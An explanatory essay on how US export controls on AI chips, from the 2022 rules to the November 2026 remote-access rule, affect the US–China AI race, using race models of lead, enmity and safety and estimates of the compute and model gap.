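# How US controls on AI chips affect the AI race with China and trust between the two countries

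## What do the US controls restrict, and how have they changed since 2022?

The United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them since October 2022, and of the fast memory those chips need since December 2024. An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions and has revised them nearly every year. People who worry about AI safety disagree about the effect. Some think the controls widen the American lead over China, and that a comfortable lead gives the leader room to slow down and take care. Others think the controls push China to hurry, hide its work, build its own chips and distrust any American offer to cooperate. Both arguments depend on which chips and buyers the rules cover, and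 on what officials said the rules were for.

### The chips and the firms that make them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for video games. Drawing images takes many small calculations that a processor can do side by side. AI models need the same kind of computation because they work by multiplying very large tables of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, rebuilt its GPUs around this task. In 2017 it added units that each carry out 64 multiply-and-add steps per tick of the chip's clock. These units sit idle unless data arrives fast enough, so the chip also carries stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Memory has become the tighter limit because 16-bit computing speed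 on Nvidia's data-center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double.

Training a frontier model (one of the most capable models existing at a given time) requires many chips. The H100, Nvidia's best chip of 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak. If training takes 10^26 operations, a realistic order of magnitude for a recent frontier model, a single H100 would need about 3,200 years. A cluster of 32,000 would need a little over five weeks, and in practice longer, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The speed of the links between chips therefore matters as well as the speed of each chip. Because training needs so many chips, anyone who can limit the number a country buys can limit the models it trains.

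That supply depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC relies on lithography machines, which print circuits with ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the newest kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Almost all HBM comes from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and an American one, Micron. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's nearest rival, AMD, had slightly overtaken it in 16-bit speed by 2025, but AMD is also American, so a buyer cannot escape US law by switching. For chipmaking machines, however, the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* stresses that the policy depends heavily on Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms have money at stake. China accounted for 29% of ASML's sales in 2023.

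### How a control works

A US export rule seldom forbids a sale outright. It requires the seller to apply to BIS for a licence, and a separate clause sets out how officials should judge the application. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under "case-by-case review", they have no default answer. The government can therefore loosen or tighten the policy a great deal by changing that clause, without changing the list of controlled chips.

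Whether an export needs a licence can depend on the product, the country, the buyer or the use. BIS restricts particular buyers through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may send controlled goods to without a licence. The list has force abroad because of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Chip factories everywhere use American tools and software, so the rule covers TSMC's output in Taiwan. In October 2023, BIS listed two Chinese designers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that any foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) then needed a US licence to send them the chips they had ordered.

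Since November 2023, the license requirement has also depended on where a company or its parent is headquartered, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. During 2025, exporters became unsure whether this rule still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that it did. "D:5" means countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

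To decide which chips are too powerful, BIS uses a measure with the name total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The formula for total processing performance (TPP) multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs about 494.75 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. It performs twice as many steps per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's result differs by bit length, the highest one counts. The calculation excludes speed gained by skipping zeros in the data.

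### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. Nvidia and AMD had disclosed part of the policy at the start of September, which caused some weeks of confusion, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A chip needed a licence if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The rule covered the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, essentially the same processors with slower links, and kept selling to China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that the drafters of the 2022 controls put too much weight on link speed, which a manufacturer could understate or make adjustable after the sale, and underrated how much a developer can do with a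 large number of weaker chips.

BIS revised the rules in October 2023, effective 17 November. It dropped the link-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip, and added a test of performance density, or TPP divided by chip area. Without the density test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from more and smaller chips. The revision took the A800 and H800 off the Chinese market. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of roughly 2,370, just under another new threshold of 2,400.

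In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). HBM needed a licence if its bandwidth exceeded 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This applied to memory sold separately; memory packaged with a processor came under the rules for the processor. The step was aimed at Chinese chip designers, who may have a decent processor but no memory fast enough to supply it with data. The same package added 140 organisations to the Entity List. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that the package also offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted matching controls.

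In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued its most ambitious rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences and controlled the export of the trained parameters of some closed models. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

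Policy towards China itself changed direction repeatedly that year. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from the chip in China. By then, however, the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. In December President Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% share of the revenue.

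The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law on 15 January. Chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay any American order. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so a Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data center in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

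Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best Nvidia chip sold in the United States with the best one Nvidia could export to China. Under the 2025 rules, the American chip had 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP). Allowing H200 exports cut that ratio to 3.54, the same as under the 2022 rule. The ratio of TPP per dollar fell from 5.16 to 2.57. These figures compare single chips, not the number China can buy, and assume that the controls work and that no other company sells China a comparable chip. Still, they suggest that this one change in licensing policy reversed most of the effect of three years of tightening on the quality of chips available to China.

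### The rule of November 2026

All these rules governed where a chip goes and barely covered who uses it remotely. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's briefing, traces the gap to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS held that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export. BIS repeated this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore rent one in a data center abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called such remote access "a path of least resistance". On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS direct power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill was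 still pending in early December.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in force since 19 November, leaves part of the old opinion in place but regulates the hardware used to provide the rented service. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip abroad needs a licence if they know it will go into a data center that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. Officials will review applications case by case. A data center that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence once it takes on Chinese customers above the limit.

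"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported the figure on the day of the announcement, and law firms that reviewed the text give the same one. At 15,832 TPP per H100, the limit equals about 758 H100s, or some 214 of Nvidia's B300, the strongest chip of 2025. This is tiny by the standards of frontier AI, since 758 H100s running at full speed would need more than four years to complete the training run of 10^26 operations described above. A Chinese customer below the limit can adapt existing models or run a modest service, but cannot train a frontier model in any useful time. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the limit applies to linked data centers as a group, so an operator cannot stay under it by spreading one customer's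 work over several connected sites. Renting from unconnected sites presumably remains possible, but would suit running finished models much better than training, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable, so lawsuits or revisions may follow. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

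BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat. A Chinese video or shopping company can therefore keep renting large numbers of American chips abroad for its feeds. The same chips can train a language model, so how well the exemption works depends on how much the chips' operator knows about what its customer is running.

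The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in five countries where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion": Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments are exempt if the recipient belongs to a company headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. BIS threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the export system for countries that tolerate evasion. It also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foundries such as TSMC, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

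The licence requirement covers only chips that leave the United States, so Chinese companies may still build data centers inside the country and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*. Smuggling, which the same analysts think has been large, was already illegal. Suppliers still reacted quickly. By 4 December, according to press reports they cite, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had put loans for related data centers on hold.

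Government agencies disagreed over the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the official press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, acknowledges that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed BIS to issue it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had resisted "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Within a year, Washington had allowed direct sales of the H200 to China and closed most of the route by which Chinese firms rented better chips elsewhere.

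### What officials said the controls were for

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set the direction for the controls in a speech. He said the United States had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. For some of them, including advanced chips, he said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

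The legal texts had narrower aims. The stated aim of the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is to restrict China's access to technologies it could use to modernise its military. The H200 rule of January 2026 mentions maintaining American technological superiority, but its conditions are meant to ensure only that computing capabilities in the buyer's country "do not exceed" those of the United States. That goal is much weaker than Sullivan's and closer to the policy he had declared obsolete.

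BIS hardened its language again in the November 2026 rule, writing that the restrictions on data centers "will undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. (The rule uses "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order had substituted that term for "artificial intelligence".) BIS still justifies the controls by military use, but their immediate target is now the training of advanced models by any Chinese company for any purpose except recommendations. None of these statements mentions giving American developers time to be careful. The dangers BIS lists in 2026 include weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which safety researchers also fear, but BIS presents them as things an adversary might do with AI, not as accidents that could happen to either side.

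## How could denying a rival chips make a race calmer or fiercer?

The idea that an American lead would give developers time for caution comes from outside the government. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete hard with China, partly because it could later "cash in" some of its lead. He argued that once AI began to improve itself rapidly, the lead would give American developers time for extra work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this plan works only if the American government wants to use its lead for safety and the Chinese government lets itself fall behind. The historical record bears on whether anyone has used a real lead this way, and theorists have studied for decades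 whether a rival's reaction would leave room to do so.

### Spending, speed and care

People use "racing" to mean at least three things: spending more, moving faster and taking less care. These can happen together. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP by 1944, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), and its leaders went ahead with the first nuclear test although some of their physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. In the space race, the United States spent over 4% of its federal budget on NASA in the mid-1960s, but the danger fell mostly on the astronauts.

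A government can also race by dropping safety rules, which requires no spending. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes officials and companies who want to do this because they think every month gained matters. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to beat China. The ban did not become law.

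Chip controls could make a race calmer in some ways and fiercer in others. A Chinese developer with fewer chips will probably train its next model later, but its government may spend heavily on chip factories. The developer may also skimp on safety tests, since they use the same scarce chips as training. The race would then look fiercer if judged only by budgets, but calmer if judged only by release dates. The risk of an accident depends most on how careful developers are, though speed also matters because it leaves less time for safety research.

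Race intensity here means how far each side speeds up, spends more and cuts back on safety because of what it expects the other to do. A company that builds data centers because customers pay for them is not racing in this sense, since it would build them even without a rival.

### Trust, communication and transparency

A government trusts another when it is confident that the other will keep an agreement and does not intend to exploit its restraint. Two governments can talk without trusting each other, and they can observe each other without talking or trusting. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) used a model of crisis bargaining to show that even "cheap talk", statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker, can change how one state sees another's intentions.

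But talk without transparency can do harm. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Americans learned that they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand. If the Soviets had opened their factories to inspection, they might have prevented much of that build-up, even if trust had not improved.

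The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated during the Cold War, despite their deep distrust. The United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think governments could share AI alignment methods for the same reason.

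The controls can therefore affect trust, communication and transparency differently. Chinese buyers of the H200 must screen their remote users, so Washington would learn more about Chinese computing from these sales than if China used only its own chips. Chinese officials might see the screening requirement as surveillance. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on the blog AI Prospects, warns that hedging one side considers reasonable looks like aggression to the other, and that diplomacy cannot entirely remove such misreadings.

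### A lead divided by enmity

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute built a simple mathematical model that lets us compare the effects of a lead and of hostility. *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016. The model covers any number of teams, but two are enough here.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so taking fewer precautions raises its score. The team with the higher score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both teams.

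A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse a team considers its rival's success than its own. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. It would then win, but its AI would work with a probability of just under *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower. The follower therefore gains nothing by challenging as long as

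*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking a challenge, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues explain this result in one line. Emery-Xu and colleagues also derive it as a special case of a more general model, and add that the follower's safety level is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. The follower has to cut its precautions that far to remain a credible threat, and this threat stops the leader from being more careful.

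The table applies the formulas to chip controls. The numbers are invented, since nobody has measured either quantity on this scale.

| Situation | Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| Controls widen the lead only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Controls widen the lead and raise enmity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% |

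If the controls widen the lead and change nothing else, they halve the risk. If they also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the risk ends up higher than before, because the lead has grown by a third and enmity by 60%. Controls reduce the risk in this model only if they raise the lead by a larger proportion than they raise enmity, which in this example means keeping enmity below about 0.67. Once the lead is as large as enmity, the leader can already choose total safety, and a wider lead does not reduce the risk further.

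Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but only the follower's affects the calculation above. If the United States is ahead, the worse Beijing thinks an American victory would be, the less cautious the United States can be. American hostility towards China matters only through its effect on Beijing's judgement.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity might be high. One is existing rivalry. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The other is the size of the prize. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners over a slightly better fighter jet, because the loser would be only slightly worse off. Chip controls could increase enmity in both ways. They are unfriendly, and they also show Beijing how much Washington thinks is at stake, especially after Sullivan's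 call for the largest possible lead. A country that has already lost access to chips may also expect America to withhold much more if it wins the race.

Supporters of strict controls can still find some support in the model. Armstrong and colleagues measure capability and safety on the same scale, where 1 is the most a team could gain by abandoning all its precautions. They also cap enmity at 1, so a team with a lead of 1 can be completely safe without falling behind, however bitter the follower is. On this reasoning, the worst policy is a half-hearted one that provokes as much enmity as a strict ban but adds little to the lead. Washington's reversals over the H20 and H200 may have come close to that.

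### What the simple model leaves out

The model's race has a single round, each team's capability is fixed, and the teams cannot spy on each other or make agreements. Fixed capability is the most serious simplification for this subject, because critics of the controls argue that denying China chips changes what it builds. If a Chinese chip industry later cut the lead in the table's last row from 0.4 to 0.2, and enmity stayed at 0.8, the leader's safety would fall to 0.25. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend treating capability as fixed by arguing that technology races are usually too short for a state to raise its budget much. But the chip controls are now four years old, which is long enough to build factories.

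Agreements could also change the result. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer. But when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. A policy that widens the gap could therefore make a bargain possible or impossible, depending on how large the gap was to begin with.

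Armstrong and colleagues also examined how the risk depends on what the teams know. Take two teams at maximum enmity whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Knowing both raises the risk here because teams that discover they are close in capability cut their precautions to get ahead. The ranking can change when enmity is lower. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each knows both.

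Emery-Xu and colleagues' more general model includes luck. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. Openness makes a race safer when decisiveness is low, because weak laggards learn that they are far behind and stop taking chances, but it makes highly decisive races more dangerous. The researchers' historical cases fit this pattern. The United States had its own satellite in orbit within four months of the Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in 1957, whereas South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. They chose these few cases as illustrations, so the cases show how the mechanism could work more than how often it does.

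Chip controls work best if more computing power reliably produces better AI, but that would also make the race decisive, which gives rivals the most reason to cut corners. If luck and clever ideas matter more than chips, the race is safer, but denying chips achieves less.

The original model also counts only the winner's precautions, as if the loser's AI never ran. Real developers release many systems along the way, and any of them could cause harm. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness contribute to disaster, the risk rose, partly because each side benefited less from its own care and so took less. In the table's last row, the follower's safety drops from 0.3 to 0.1. If a Chinese AI accident could harm Americans, that drop would matter even with the United States ahead throughout.

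### The frustrated laggard

A wider lead can be dangerous for another reason. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states learn over time. In each period, each state decides whether to deploy a risky technology and how powerful a version to use. The most powerful version a state can build is also the one it understands least. In one numerical example, deploying at the limit of a state's knowledge carries an 11% chance of disaster per attempt, compared with 1% for deploying one level below it.

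A laggard that wants to compete immediately has to deploy the most capable system it can build. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, with far less risk. A tie can therefore be safer than a gap when enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology still has a decent chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those who are level have too much to lose by cheating, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cheating. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

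Controls that push China from near parity to somewhat behind would then increase the danger, while controls that left it hopelessly behind would reduce it. Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread so quickly that no lead lasts more than months. If that is right, China seems much closer to being somewhat behind than hopelessly behind. The model has only three levels of knowledge, so it can't be used to work out how many months or chips separate those two positions. Stafford and colleagues warn against using it to decide how wide a gap should be. They think that building institutions to reduce enmity may work better than adjusting the gap.

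They also found that time spent on safety can backfire. With an enmity of 0.3, both states always deployed their most powerful version when the chance of disaster per attempt was below about 17%, but held it back when the chance was above about 20%. A leader that used its extra time to cut the risk from 21% to 16% could make a disaster more likely overall, because both sides would then deploy the version they had been holding back. Larger improvements did reduce the danger, but a short lead might allow only enough safety research to make both sides more willing to take the risk.

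### How denial could create enmity

All these models assume the rivals are hostile. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) tried to explain why even states that would rather leave each other alone can come to fear one another. He describes a security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself leave other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping. The same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, so Germany had a reason to fear it whatever the British intended.

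Jervis found that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does instead of arming at the first ambiguous sign. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb reasoned this way. They thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviets moved ahead for a time, while supporters expected a catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. The opponents' reasoning is close to the argument that a lead in chips lets America relax.

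But the argument tends to omit Jervis's qualification that a state that becomes secure by being much more powerful than others also gains a base from which to exploit them, so the others grow worried and arm. Cooperation is most likely when being cheated would not hurt a state badly but a collapse of cooperation would. Trade in chips gives both countries something to lose from a collapse. Controls may make the United States less vulnerable to China, but they also remove some of its reasons to keep relations good.

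Dependence on foreign supplies makes the problem worse. Jervis observes that countries that are not self-sufficient try to secure what they would need in wartime, which he says partly explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. The Chinese government can secure its supply of chips much more peacefully, by making its own. It may do so even if it would prefer to keep buying Nvidia's, because no international authority can guarantee the supply. An American promise would not help much either, since leaders cannot bind their successors and, as Washington's reversals over the H20 showed, a single administration does not always stick to its own policy.

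In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of what happens when one state puts pressure on another. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"* summarises them. In the spiral model, a state punishes another to improve its behaviour. The target becomes angry or frightened and behaves worse, and the first state concludes that the punishment was too mild. In the deterrence model, the mistake is to make concessions, because the other side takes them as a sign of weakness and demands more.

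Under the spiral model, China would respond to each new chip restriction with more spending, more secrecy and retaliation, and the United States would see this as proof that it needed further restrictions. Under the deterrence model, China would moderate its aims when the United States stood firm, and would respond to an offer such as the H200 chip by pressing for something better.

The MIT notes also list conditions that favour one model over the other. Firmness makes more sense when the other state is strong, when it knows it is an aggressor, and when the goods in dispute would add to its power to take more later. China is strong, and a chip sold today can help train models useful in a later contest, so two of these conditions support firmness. The two governments would never agree on whether China is an aggressor.

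Neither model fits the controls perfectly, because both deal with attempts to change a rival's behaviour. The American rules limit what China can do, which doesn't require its consent, and they set no terms for getting the chips back. Supporters can therefore fully accept the spiral model and still favour the controls, provided that China's lost computing power outweighs the added hostility.

It also matters whether a spiral would rest on a misunderstanding. The MIT notes attribute many spirals to governments that overlook their own part in provoking the other side. If American officials see the controls as a narrow military precaution and Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy, then talking could help. But *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as a rational foundation for the spiral model, so two states that want only security can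 end up competing even if they understand each other well. In that case, only changing the policy would calm the race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, but they fear that American talk of a race could provoke it into starting.

### What would count as evidence

The claim that controls make AI development safer has two parts. The first is that controls make the American lead larger than it would otherwise be. Evidence for this would be Chinese developers delaying or shrinking their models for lack of chips, or the gap widening some time after each tightening of the controls. The second is that American developers use the lead to be more cautious. Evidence for this would be developers postponing a training run or release and saying their lead allows it, but hurrying when a Chinese rival gets close. If they treated a wide lead as a reason to go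 faster, or cited China as a reason to hurry just as often whatever the size of the gap, the claim would be doubtful even if the controls held China back exactly as intended.

A rise in Chinese spending would also not be enough to show that controls make the race worse. The rise should follow the restrictions and be largest in the goods they cover, and Chinese officials should give the restrictions as a reason for it, in plans or statements. Signs that China was taking less care would be stronger evidence than spending. These include weaker safety testing, earlier release of untested systems, and the cancellation of safety talks in direct response to a new rule. It would count against the claim if Chinese companies kept publishing their methods and Chinese officials kept attending safety talks after each tightening.

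Judging the controls by these observations requires a comparison with what China would have done without them, which nobody can observe directly. The gap might have shrunk faster without the controls, so a shrinking gap does not prove that they failed. Nor does growth in Chinese chipmaking prove that they backfired, because the Chinese government was already investing heavily in domestic chip production in 2022, as Stafford and colleagues noted that November. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, so any surge in Chinese AI investment from 2023 onwards has at least two plausible causes.

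Some comparisons can help show whether US restrictions drive Chinese behaviour. Researchers can check whether Chinese spending rose above its trend from before October 2022, and whether it rose more for AI chips than for other technologies that Beijing wants to master but Washington does not restrict. Washington has also both tightened and loosened the rules since 2025, and if restrictions drive Chinese behaviour, it should respond to both changes. But a lack of response to loosening would be hard to interpret, because chip factories take years to build and a government that has been cut off once has good reason to finish them even after sales resume.

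## How far behind is China, and how much of the gap is due to the controls?

In November 2026 the largest American AI data center had about 14 times the computing power of one of China's largest. A few weeks later, the best Chinese model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best American model on the market. The controls restrict chips, but a developer deciding whether it can risk slowing down will look mainly at its rival's models. Whether the controls have given the United States a useful lead therefore depends on how much a shortage of chips slows the progress of China's models.

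### The gap in computing power

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. The result leaves out memory, software and the links between chips, so it overstates how useful a chip is if it has a high peak speed but is hard to use.

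One of the largest Chinese sites is a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). They identified the cooling units in satellite photographs and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the servers can draw. They used water vapour and moving fans to tell which buildings were running, and estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips had been available to fill them.

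Huawei's Horinger campus has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current total.

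Comparing single sites would exaggerate the gap if China spread its chips more widely, but the national totals are also far apart. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so its chips are weaker on average. Epoch worked mainly from customs records, which is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Chips later smuggled into China from another country would probably count towards that country's total.

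Official Chinese figures also put China far behind. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) gives a national total of 788 exaflops in June 2025, or 788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second. That is the computing power of about 800,000 H100s, less than Colossus 2 alone has now. Tao also cites estimates that put the American advantage at five to ten times, so the sevenfold figure is a reasonable but imprecise middle value.

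American companies also spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan 2026), testimony to a committee of Congress, reports that Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. On average, each of the four American companies planned to spend about nine times as much in 2026 as Alibaba plans to spend per year.

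### The gap in models

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores older and newer models on one scale. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that score 93 days earlier. By 3 December, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had 368 points.

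A lag measured this way grows by a day each day until the follower publishes a better model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. The measured gap also depends on the index used. When Moonshot first offered the model online in October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis had given it 55 points on another of its scales, ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only one American model, which had 58.

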